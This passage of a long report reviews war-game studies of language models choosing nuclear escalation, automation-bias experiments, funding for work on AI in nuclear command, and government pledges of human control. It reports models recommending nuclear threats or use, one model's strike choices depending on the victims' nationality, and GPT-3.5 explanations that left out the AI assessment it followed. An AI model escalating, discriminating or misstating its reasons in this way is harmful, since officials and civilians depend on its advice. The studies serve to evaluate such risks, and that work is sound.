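| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base | Ordering a nuclear attack | 0–0.2% of actions; about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | The game had no nuclear option | – |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Any move at or above "limited nuclear use" on a 30-step ladder | 95% of games |
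| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Recommending the use of nuclear force | Under 2% of answers |

The two older studies, both from 2024, tested models that are long out of date, so their results are outdated too, but their designs are still instructive. In Rivera and colleagues' game, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them often. It once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

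The paper's best-known finding, that every model escalated, depends on the scoring method. The researchers added up points for each action according to its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for leaving things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-4 took no violent action but averaged 9.8 points, while Llama-2-Chat used violence and occasionally nuclear weapons and averaged 4.4. GPT-4 seems to have scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, so a model that acted often could look more dangerous than one that used violence.

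Of the four studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues had human players. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia and organised them into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president on a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats, choosing among 21 actions over two moves. The models then played the same game by simulating a team's discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the humans did. That number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like the experts.

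This study's results are more mixed than Payne suggests when he cites it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were also more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. The models failed more clearly at imitating people, which is a good reason not to use a simulated cabinet to predict what a real one would do. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did, and the simulated teams hardly disagreed with each other.

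Payne's tournament seems to support the grantmakers more strongly than any other study. Three then-current models played 21 games against each other or copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear use, as Payne defined it, occurred in 95% of games, and 76% reached the level at which one side threatened the other's cities.

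There are several reasons to be careful with the 95%:

- Threatening to destroy cities is higher on the ladder than limited nuclear use, so a side that made this threat crossed the line for "use" even if it had fired nothing. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.
- The game included accidents. Moves at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of jumping one to three steps up the ladder, and the results counted the higher step. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen something lower.
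- A game gives a model many chances. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use only 2% of the time, independently on each turn, nearly half of such games would still include it.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after one side had used nuclear weapons, which gave both sides a reason to do so. The models could not see the point values, but they could see how the territory changed. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models.

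The briefings also encouraged escalation. One told the model that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Another warned that its allies would desert it if it backed down. A person who believed these briefings might also have used nuclear weapons. No people played the game, so nobody knows how much of the result is specific to AI.

Payne found that GPT-5.2 crossed the line for nuclear use in about one in six of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. He concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may not be safe in another. The deadline may not be the only cause, since the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories, as he partly acknowledges. His conclusion holds either way, because a test in a calm setting would have missed the behaviour.

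Payne also found that no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing badly. Conceding meant losing territory under the rules, so this result too may reflect the game as much as the models. The tournament does show that the safety training of early 2026 did not stop these models from choosing nuclear weapons when the instructions made that look like the way to win.

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tests language models as advisers, which is closer to how a military might use them. It was a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, the model had to recommend one of five options to a named nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear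 force. The researchers put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

This test and Payne's tournament both included GPT-5.2. As advisers, GPT-5.2 and every other model recommended nuclear force in under 2% of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. These results give little support to the fear that AI will push for nuclear strikes, but the grantmakers were mostly worried about smaller steps that frighten the other side, which include nuclear threats.

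The advice was also inconsistent. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its answers. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. A model can also be consistent without being cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and recommended nuclear force most often.

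Changing which country the models advised made more difference than adding alarming language. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Payne saw a far larger shift in GPT-5.2, which suggests that the contest, the scoring and the sequence of earlier moves also mattered in his games, not only the alarming language.

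Jensen and colleagues tested a narrow form of advice, in which a model could not propose a private message to the enemy or ask for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat 15% of the time is more hawkish than the officials it would advise. Scale AI has worked on military decision systems for the US government, according to Rivera and colleagues. The company states in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

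There is little evidence on the models of late 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a country can save 1,000 of its own civilians only by a strike that kills 1,000 of the enemy's. Despite the title, the strike is conventional. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered it in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern. The samples are small, but they are enough to show that testing one model may reveal little about a closely related one.

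*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. League and Dawson ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with AI players, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It could come from the training data, the instructions, the game's rules or some mixture, and each would need a different remedy.

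Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no war game relying on language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions until someone has made a safety case for it that outsiders can audit. One of his concerns, which applies directly to the game by Rivera and colleagues, is that when a model also decides what happens after each move, its choice of words can itself produce escalation. He thinks such games should be used, for now, to look for faults in AI systems that might influence decisions. On that view, Payne's tournament is useful for stress-testing models, but it is a poor way to forecast what would happen in a real crisis.

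### Playing a leader and ranking a warning

None of these games tested the kind of AI most likely to be used in missile warning. A program that sorts infrared signals assigns a label or a probability to an event. It has no rival to beat or territory to win, and engineers can judge it by its false alarms and missed attacks. A high rate of nuclear use in Payne's tournament is therefore not evidence that such a program would raise more false alarms. The aircraft experiments are a better guide because they show what people do with a label from a machine.

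A language model that drafts options for a president would fall between the two. Its instructions would describe what the state wants, which would give it a goal of some kind and could shift its advice as Payne's briefings did. But it would not make the final choice, and the people reading its draft would have other sources.

The two kinds of software could also work in sequence. The thesis tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same five crises as its human participants, with ten runs in each condition. Without the supposed AI assessment, neither model launched in the last crisis. When given a previously reliable assessment, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5's explanation cited the warning indicators and did not mention the assessment. Both models are old and the samples are tiny, but Shanahan worries about this kind of chained error.

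### How far the evidence supports the premise

The experiments make it plausible that AI advice could lead to escalation, because people sometimes follow a machine against evidence they can see, and language models sometimes recommend nuclear threats. They do not show that such advice would make escalation more likely on average, which depends on what people would have done without it.

Suppose officials without AI would make a nuclear threat in a share *h* of crises, and a model would recommend one in a share *m*. Suppose also that when the two disagree, officials adopt the model's answer a share *s* of the time, whether or not it recommends a threat. The advice then changes the rate of nuclear threats by *s* × (*m* − *h*). If *s* is 20% and *m* is 15%, officials who would have made threats in 10% of crises make them in 11%, while officials who would have made them in 20% make them in 19%.

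Automation bias can reduce escalation if the machine is more cautious than the people it advises. The experiments give rough values for *s* and *m*, though from different tasks, and almost no evidence about *h*. Lamparth and colleagues measured human choices, but without nuclear options. The thesis also measured human choices, but its volunteers were mostly inexperienced.

The rare failure that Rautenbach feared may also not show up in averages. No experiment of this size can measure whether such a failure would do more harm than the false alarms that better software prevents.

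The studies of people also had differing results. The cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, while nearly a third of the thesis participants launched after a reliable adviser went wrong. The cadets had better training and could check the answer against a guide. The thesis participants had less than two minutes to weigh 25 indicators, and their adviser had just been right four times. Their conditions were more like those of a nuclear warning, but they were less like the people who would handle one, so it would be a mistake to cite only the figure that suits an argument.

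A direct test would put serving officers and officials into a simulated nuclear crisis and assign them at random to work with no adviser, a human analyst, warning software or a language model that proposes options. The human and the machine would have to give the same advice in the same words so that researchers could distinguish trust in AI from trust in advice generally. One experiment could do most of the work that researchers have already proposed. Jensen and colleagues call for expert answers to their scenarios and for studies of people working with models, while Kahn and colleagues want to test mid-career and senior officers and to study teams.

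Participants would first need to work through dozens of cases with their AI adviser, because the fear is that trust builds up over a long good record. Some would then face a false alarm and others a real attack, so that ignoring every warning would not count as good judgment. Besides launches, the researchers should record alerts, missile movements and threats, which are steps a government might take on weak evidence. Even then, participants would not believe that millions of people were about to die.

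Such a test would need more people than the thesis had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 9% to 18%, researchers would need about 220 people in each group, more than the total number of experts Lamparth and colleagues recruited. They would need fewer people if each person faced several crises, though a failure would surprise each person only once.

If officers followed wrong advice from an AI no more often than wrong advice from a colleague, the case for treating AI in nuclear command as a special danger would be much weaker, and funders might do more good by improving intelligence and warning of every kind. If officers followed the AI's wrong advice more often, but seeing it fail in training removed the difference, the remedy would be a training programme. The case for keeping AI out of the warning chain would be strongest if officers still believed the AI's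 wrong advice when they had training, time and an independent sensor to check.

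## How much money the work receives and what it would have to achieve

Funders of work on AI in nuclear command argue partly that it is neglected, and that the first grants may therefore achieve more than the same sum would in a crowded field. Public records support the claim that the work receives little money. Grants with published sums since September 2024 total between $0.5 million and $5.4 million, depending on what one counts. But some established nuclear work receives about as little, and a small budget does not prove that a larger one would do much good.

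### Philanthropic money for nuclear issues

The usual source of funding figures for the whole field is the Peace and Security Funding Map. Candid, a non-profit that collects data on foundations, and the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, keep this database. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question that the forecasting site Manifold seems to have posted in 2022, includes six years of the database's totals.

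| Year | Grants for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

On these figures, funding fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, but the actual fall may be smaller. In their printed index for 2017, Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group (2019) counted $48.1 million in 203 nuclear grants, about $25 million less than Manifold gives for the same year. Foundations may have reported more grants after the index was printed, or Candid may have changed which grants it classed as nuclear. If late reports explain the gap, the 2021 total was probably also too low when Manifold copied it. The series ends before the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest donors, had finished leaving the field.

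An average over several years is more reliable than a single year's figure. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used the same database to estimate that private donors gave about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Toma compares this with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government was spending. The comparison shows how small the independent field is, but it is a poor measure of neglect because the government money pays for nuclear forces, not for work to prevent their use.

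### MacArthur's exit

Between 2015 and 2020 the MacArthur Foundation gave $100 million to nuclear work as a "Big Bet", its term for a time-limited programme with an ambitious goal. This one aimed to end the production of material that could be used in weapons and eliminate the stockpiles. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, outside evaluators found in 2020 that grantees had developed credible policy proposals, contributed to small reductions in nuclear material and helped keep talks between governments open. But the evaluators saw no way for the programme to reach its two targets, a stronger set of nuclear agreements and institutions by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030.

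The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave nuclear security funding after a final "capstone" programme. The first 28 organisations received $21.3 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The foundation later added 14 grants worth more than $6 million and put the programme's total at over $30 million. The money went to bringing new people into the field, questioning deterrence theory, managing the security risks of nuclear power as a climate measure, and keeping important organisations and dialogues going. AI was not one of the programme's themes. Schlater (2024) reports in *Remaining Hopeful Amid Global Security Challenges* that the foundation made its last payments at the end of 2023.

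Toma had expected a fairly small loss of about $5 million, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year, which would have replaced most of MacArthur's $15 million. But a December 2022 update to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* changed the initial budget from up to $10 million to "to be determined" while Longview looked for new donors. Without Longview's money, Toma's figures would imply annual funding for the field of about $32 million instead of $42 million. Both totals are projections, and neither includes what other donors have done since.

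The field had been losing donors for decades. In *Reclaiming Relevance*, Persbo and Seyle (2025) cite a former MacArthur vice president's count of foundations making grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 ten years later. Persbo and Seyle think donors left partly because they doubted their grants had made a difference. Funders of AI work could develop the same doubts if they judge it by whether the nuclear powers sign an agreement. A nearer goal, such as persuading a military to test two warning sensors for shared errors, would be easier to check and might remain achievable even if diplomacy went badly for a decade.

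### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

The largest recent attempt to rebuild the field began in April 2025. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million, of which Carnegie would provide up to $4 million over two years. Founders Pledge, Longview, an anonymous donor and PAX sapiens, a peacebuilding organisation, joined at the start. Persbo and Seyle, both of PAX sapiens, explain that each member chooses its own projects, but members can compare assessments and match each other's funding. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that the fund would focus particularly on reducing risk and on how nuclear weapons interact with space and AI.

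Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists twelve winners from nearly 500 applications, with $5.44 million shared among them. The table sorts the winners by main subject, as inferred from their titles and published aims.

| Subject | Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and conflict in space | Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Council on Strategic Risks, Foreign Policy Research Institute | $1,362,000 | 25% |
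| Controlling escalation after limited nuclear use | Atlantic Council, New America | $1,330,000 | 24% |
| Relations with China and Russia | Center for a New American Security, Carnegie Endowment | $507,500 | 9% |
| Modelling the effects of nuclear war | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $491,000 | 9% |
| Estimating China's nuclear programme | Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | $473,500 | 9% |
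| Simulating escalation with AI agents | Search for Common Ground | $450,000 | 8% |
| Crisis channels | Inter Mediate | $440,000 | 8% |
| Confidence-building on emerging technologies | Perry World House | $385,000 | 7% |

No title mentions AI. The closest match is the project on competition between the United States and China and the risks of emerging technologies at Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The project may well cover AI in command systems.

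Space received a quarter of the money and AI in nuclear command received no award of its own, but the list of winners does not show why. The consortium's members may have been funding AI work separately. Carnegie's AI training programme and Longview's renewed grant for research on AI in NC3 both date from the month before the announcement. The consortium may also have received few good proposals on AI, or reviewers may have preferred other subjects.

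The awards show that neglect can change quickly. About a third of the money went to limiting a nuclear war or modelling its effects. Founders Pledge had estimated that this "right-of-boom" work received at most one-thirtieth of the field's funding. One round of grants is a small part of that funding, but a donor who relied on the older estimate would miss the change.

The consortium also depends heavily on Carnegie Corporation of New York, which gave $2.985 million to eight projects, or 55% of everything the consortium awarded. Founders Pledge contributed about $40,000, all of it to Inter Mediate. If Carnegie left, as MacArthur did, the other members would have to more than double their giving to fund a similar round.

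A second call opened in April 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) mentions AI together with space and cyber under a broad heading on escalation that also covers weaknesses in command and control. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, and had to name the people they wanted to influence and explain how influencing them would reduce nuclear risk. The call closed on 29 May, with decisions likely in late autumn or winter. The consortium had announced no awards by early December. If the members pay everything they first promised, about $4.8 million of the original sum remains, not counting any money from the Global Challenges Foundation, which joined later.

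### Grants for AI outside the consortium

Most of the money dedicated to AI comes from individual funders. The largest grant with a published sum and a clear focus on nuclear operations is the $500,000 that Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the Arms Control Association and its partners in October 2025. *Firebreaks*, the European Leadership Network's web page for the project, promises a menu of specific safety and security measures and notes that a decade of research has already explored how AI could destabilise a crisis.

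Carnegie's $400,000 training programme and Founders Pledge's two grants of $100,000, for arms control training and the Asilomar Dialogues, bring the total to $1.1 million.

Other grants cover AI along with other subjects. The Future of Life Institute paid $1.5 million for an 18-month project completed in May 2026. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists nuclear command and control as one of the project's five subjects, so an equal split would put $300,000 into it. Founders Pledge's $400,000 grant on ending a nuclear war also covers more than AI. Carnegie's October 2025 round also included four grants of $500,000 each on how new technologies affect nuclear decisions, mobile missiles and submarines, or deterrence in general. All four probably cover AI to some extent.

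| What counts as AI work | Total since September 2024 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the grant for safety measures in nuclear operations | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |
| Also training and dialogues devoted to AI and nuclear weapons or arms control | $1.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Also the full value of every mixed grant above, including Perry World House | $5.4 million | $2.6 million |

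The broadest total is certainly too high, because most of the mixed funding pays for work on other subjects. The narrowest total is too low because it leaves out Longview's two grants for work on AI in NC3, the size of which neither Longview nor the Institute for Security and Technology has published. If each grant were worth $500,000, including them would triple the narrowest total.

Even so, the sums are small next to single grants for other nuclear work. In January 2024 Founders Pledge advised outside donors on a $2.5 million grant to the Carnegie Endowment for its "Averting Armageddon" project, more than twice the $1.1 million. Carnegie's two grants devoted to AI make up about 8% of the $11.4 million it awarded in its October 2025 and January 2026 rounds.

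### What the count misses

Governments pay for research too, and their budgets are much larger. In December 2025, NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, renewed a $25 million university grant for five years (NNSA, 2025). At $5 million a year, that grant alone is about twice the broadest count of AI grants. It supports nuclear science and security in general, and the announcement doesn't specify an amount for AI in command systems. The count also leaves out studies funded by the Departments of Energy and Defense, and any classified testing.

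AI companies may study military uses of their models without publishing a budget. Universities and think tanks can also spend general grants on AI. Carnegie's January 2026 round, for example, gave $800,000 to Princeton and $600,000 to Harvard for broad programmes of nuclear research. Some of that money could easily pay for a paper on automated warning.

These omissions matter more for testing than for dialogue or independent criticism, because government money is a much better substitute for philanthropic grants in testing. Suppose the Pentagon spent $50 million a year testing AI for missile warning. An outside group with $1 million and no access to the software would add little to that testing. But a Pentagon team is unlikely to discuss a weakness in the system with Chinese experts, or to argue in public that the United States should not buy it.

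### A break-even calculation

An illustrative calculation can show what AI work would have to achieve to match established work. The numbers are invented, though the budgets are of roughly the right size. For each programme,

benefit per dollar = *P* × *s* × *r* ÷ *C*

where

- *P* is the chance of nuclear war in a given year;
- *s* is the share of that chance which the work addresses;
- *r* is the fraction of that share which the work removes;
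- *C* is the yearly cost.

Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war, *P*, is 0.5%, and established work addresses 60% of the risk, removes 0.1% of that share and costs $25 million a year. The work then lowers the yearly chance of nuclear war by three in a million (0.005 × 0.6 × 0.001). If a war would kill a billion people, that prevents 3,000 deaths a year on average, at about $8,300 each.

Suppose AI work costs $5 million a year. That is about twice the broadest count above, to allow for unpublished grant sums, including Longview's. With a fifth of the budget, the work has to lower the yearly chance of war by a fifth as much, or 0.6 in a million. The share of the total risk it must address depends on how much of that risk it can remove.

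| Fraction of its share that AI work removes (*r*) | Share of nuclear risk it must address to break even (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.3% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 12% |
| 0.02% | 60% |

*P* does not affect these results, because it is the same for both programmes. Two donors can disagree about how likely nuclear war is and still agree on which programme to fund. They would need *P* only to compare nuclear work with other causes, such as malaria nets.

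The first row is the most favourable to AI work. It rests on the very strong assumption that, with a fifth of the money, the AI programme removes ten times as large a fraction of its part of the problem as established work does of its own. That would make AI work 50 times as effective per dollar within its part. In the last row, a dollar removes the same fraction of either problem, so AI work breaks even only if it addresses as much of the total risk as established work does. In this model, neglectedness matters only if it makes *r* large for the money spent.

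To remove 1% of AI-related risk, the grants might have to make governments 10 percentage points more likely to adopt a safeguard that removes a tenth of that risk. That would be a remarkable return on $5 million. To remove 0.1%, they would have to make adoption one percentage point more likely, which seems possible for a well-connected group working on a rule that officials already partly support, such as keeping two warning sensors independent.

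The forecasting study described earlier gives another rough check. Its specialists thought $500 million would raise the chance of an agreement on AI in NC3 by 10 percentage points. At the same rate, $5 million would raise it by 0.1 points, so *r* would be at most 0.1% even if the agreement removed all AI-related risk. AI work would then have to address at least 12% of nuclear risk. The specialists also thought the agreement would cut total risk by 20%, which implies that AI accounts for at least 20% of the risk, so AI work would meet the threshold. The superforecasters thought $500 million would raise the chance by only 3 points and that the agreement would cut total risk by 7%. AI work would fall well short on their figures, unless they believed AI accounted for far more of the risk than the agreement could remove.

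This check has two weaknesses. The figures for established work are still invented, and the first $5 million may achieve more than 1% of what $500 million would, because a campaign can start with its best opportunities.

Several other considerations would move the break-even point:

- If the Pentagon would have found half of the same problems without any grants, *r* falls by half and the required share doubles, from 12% to 24% in the third row.
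- If a design rule shaped warning systems that stayed in service for 20 years, while a round of talks helped for only ten, the required share would halve.
- If better testing standards mainly persuaded a military to install AI that it would otherwise have left out, *r* could be negative, and no share of the risk would be large enough.

### Why low funding does not settle the comparison

Almost any activity looks neglected if the category is narrow enough. AI in NC3 receives far less than "nuclear issues" as a whole, but so does every other single topic. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that backchannel diplomacy involving the United States receives $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. That total covers talks on every subject and is about as much as the broadest count of AI grants. Neglect alone therefore gives a donor no reason to prefer AI to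 backchannel diplomacy.

Low funding can also be justified, since donors may have concluded that outsiders could do little about a problem. MacArthur gave capable grantees $100 million for work on nuclear material and still did not get near its targets, so a shortage of money was not the main obstacle. In nuclear command the obstacle may be secrecy, because ten more research teams would not help much if none could learn what software a warning centre uses.

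Some funders have also had more money than they were ready to spend. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* shows that the fund took in $8.3 million in 2025, gave out $1.7 million and had $7.5 million available on 3 December. Much of that balance may have been due to timing, since donations were strong late in the year and the fund planned to spend most of the money over the following quarters. But the fund also had to find good projects across AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, and few people understand both machine learning and nuclear command. Carnegie's programme trains such people, though they will need years to reach influential jobs.

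A donor deciding on the next grant needs to know what that grant would add, which can differ from the average benefit of the whole programme. By Longview Philanthropy's figures, the consortium's first round left some $63 million of promising proposals unfunded, and a new AI project has to be better than the best of them. A $500,000 grant might well meet that standard if it got two militaries to test whether their warning sensors fail together. But a donor could probably find something better among the unfunded proposals than another report on why AI could be dangerous.

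## What governments have declared about human control of launch decisions

All five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have said that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons, though in different documents and different words. Some of the promises cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand, which are what the grantmakers worry about.

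Kimball collected most of the official wording in the notes to his July 2026 speech. The table also includes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's November account of an agreement with China.

| Date | Who made the statement | Main words | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | "Human control and involvement" in actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper |
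| 2023 | United States, for other governments to join | Almost the same words, later removed | Draft of a voluntary declaration |
| 2024 | US Congress | AI must not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in legislation |
| November 2024 | China and the United States | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Each government's account of a meeting |
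| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Systems that contain AI should stay under "human control and oversight" | Resolution addressed to nuclear-weapon states |
| May 2026 | Russia | "Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | National report |
| 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use | National report |
| November 2026 | Bessent, describing an agreement between Trump and Xi | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Television interview |

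### The 2022 promise and the clause that disappeared

France, the United Kingdom and the United States called their 2022 promise long-standing policy, so they were not announcing a new limit on AI. It is still one of the broadest statements in the table because the word "informing" extends it to the officers who judge a missile warning and the staff who prepare strike options before the president gives an order. The word "executing" also covers the people who transmit the order and the crews who fire.

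The word "critical" is open to interpretation. It clearly covers a program that judges whether a missile track is real, since a decision on nuclear use could depend on it, and clearly excludes one that predicts when a generator will fail. It could be read either way for a language model that summarises the day's intelligence for the officer who briefs the president, and each government can settle that for itself in secret. The promise also allows AI in all of these jobs, as long as people stay involved and in control.

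In 2023 the State Department included almost the same sentence in its first draft of a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but with "should maintain" where the three allies had written "will maintain". The published version omits the sentence. The three allies' promise still stood, but other governments could join the declaration without making it. Kimball adds that diplomacy on these principles has stalled under the second Trump administration, which wants to adopt autonomous weapons and military AI faster.

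### The Biden–Xi statement and the American law

Presidents Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, and both governments reported afterwards that they had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for care in developing military AI. The statement matters mainly because China joined it, since Kimball's list includes no other Chinese commitment.

The Biden-Xi statement covers much less than the 2022 paper. It does not specify who assesses a warning, who drafts the options, how an order travels to the weapons, or even which human must decide. The Soviet Perimeter system, with its small crew in a bunker, would arguably have met this standard.

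The two governments also had no regular talks in which officials could work out what the sentence meant. Their last meeting on nuclear arms control was a year earlier, in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China chose not to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

Even if the dialogues that Founders Pledge helped to fund contributed to this statement, its promise covers only the final decision and does not address the grantmakers' main worry. Singer's complaint that such pledges rule out what no leader wants applies more to this statement than to the 2022 paper.

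In 2024 Congress made it US policy that bringing AI into nuclear command and control must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. "Positive" most naturally means that a person must act before a weapon is launched. On that reading, a system that launched automatically unless an officer cancelled within a minute would violate the policy, even though a person could have stopped it.

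The clause therefore protects the part of the American process that already has the most human checks, such as the two-person crews who compare an order with sealed codes. It applies after the president has decided, so it does not cover how the president came to believe an attack was under way. It also applies only to the United States, and a later Congress could change it.

### The General Assembly resolution and the 2026 national reports

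On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not already done so to adopt and publish national policies stating that systems that integrate AI will remain under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

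The first element is unusually broad because it applies to the system itself, not only to the moment of decision. It would cover software that combines satellite data in peacetime as well as software that proposes targets during a war. The resolution also calls for a published policy, which outsiders can look for. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and this one leaves each government to write its own text. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "nuclear-weapon State" means only the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, it made no request of India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

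Russia and the United States described their policies in national reports for the treaty's 2026 review conference. These reports look like the kind of publication the Assembly had requested. But governments submit national reports to these conferences anyway, and neither passage Kimball quotes refers to the resolution.

Russia's statement applies to "the field of nuclear weapons" as a whole. It adds that the highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight, and calls the approach "an immutable constant" despite technological progress. But it does not name any action that a person must take or approve, so a Russian official could say that human judgment was decisive whether an officer had spent ten minutes questioning an alarm or two seconds accepting it.

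The American report is more specific. The United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate or terminate" nuclear use. Compared with the 2022 paper, this version has two advantages:

- It drops the word "critical", so officials cannot exempt a piece of software by calling its work minor.
- It explicitly covers decisions to end nuclear use. If software wrongly reported that an enemy was still firing after a ceasefire, this promise would apply. The Biden–Xi statement would not, because it concerns only the decision to use the weapons.

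The new version is weaker in another respect. The 2022 paper promised human control as well as involvement for each critical action. The report promises only a human in the loop, and does not require one at every step. One officer approving a finished assessment might satisfy that promise, even if software had done all the earlier work.

The report shows that the United States kept the word "informing" after a change of president. The Trump administration has shown little interest in the 2023 declaration, yet it told the other parties to the treaty that people would stay involved both before and after the president decides. Advocates who want the United States to accept a rule about warning software can build on wording the government has already published.

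The review conference ended without a consensus document for the third time in a row, so it added no collective statement to the Russian and American governments' descriptions of themselves. Kimball blames the five recognised nuclear powers for removing any passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft called only for "constructive dialogue".

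### Wider talks and appeals from outside government

Governments have also discussed military AI at the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Kimball thinks the summits have done important work but lack enough support from the United States, Russia and China. He also thinks their agenda, which runs from AI safety and innovation to autonomous weapons, leaves limited room for nuclear command. He found the informal exchanges on military AI under another General Assembly resolution, 80/58, similarly inconclusive.

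Scientists and other private citizens have issued stronger appeals. Nobel laureates made a declaration in Chicago in 2025, and a group of laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists issued another from Rome in July 2026. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the Rome group wanted governments to act now to avoid reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations, with help from the companies developing the most advanced models. Kimball spoke at the related assembly in nearby Castel Gandolfo, on a panel with an OpenAI employee.

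These documents are non-governmental and commit no state to anything. They can still spread an idea before officials are ready to adopt it, and laureates can criticise a government more freely than its allies can. But counting these appeals together with official statements on AI and nuclear weapons would greatly exaggerate how much governments have promised.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

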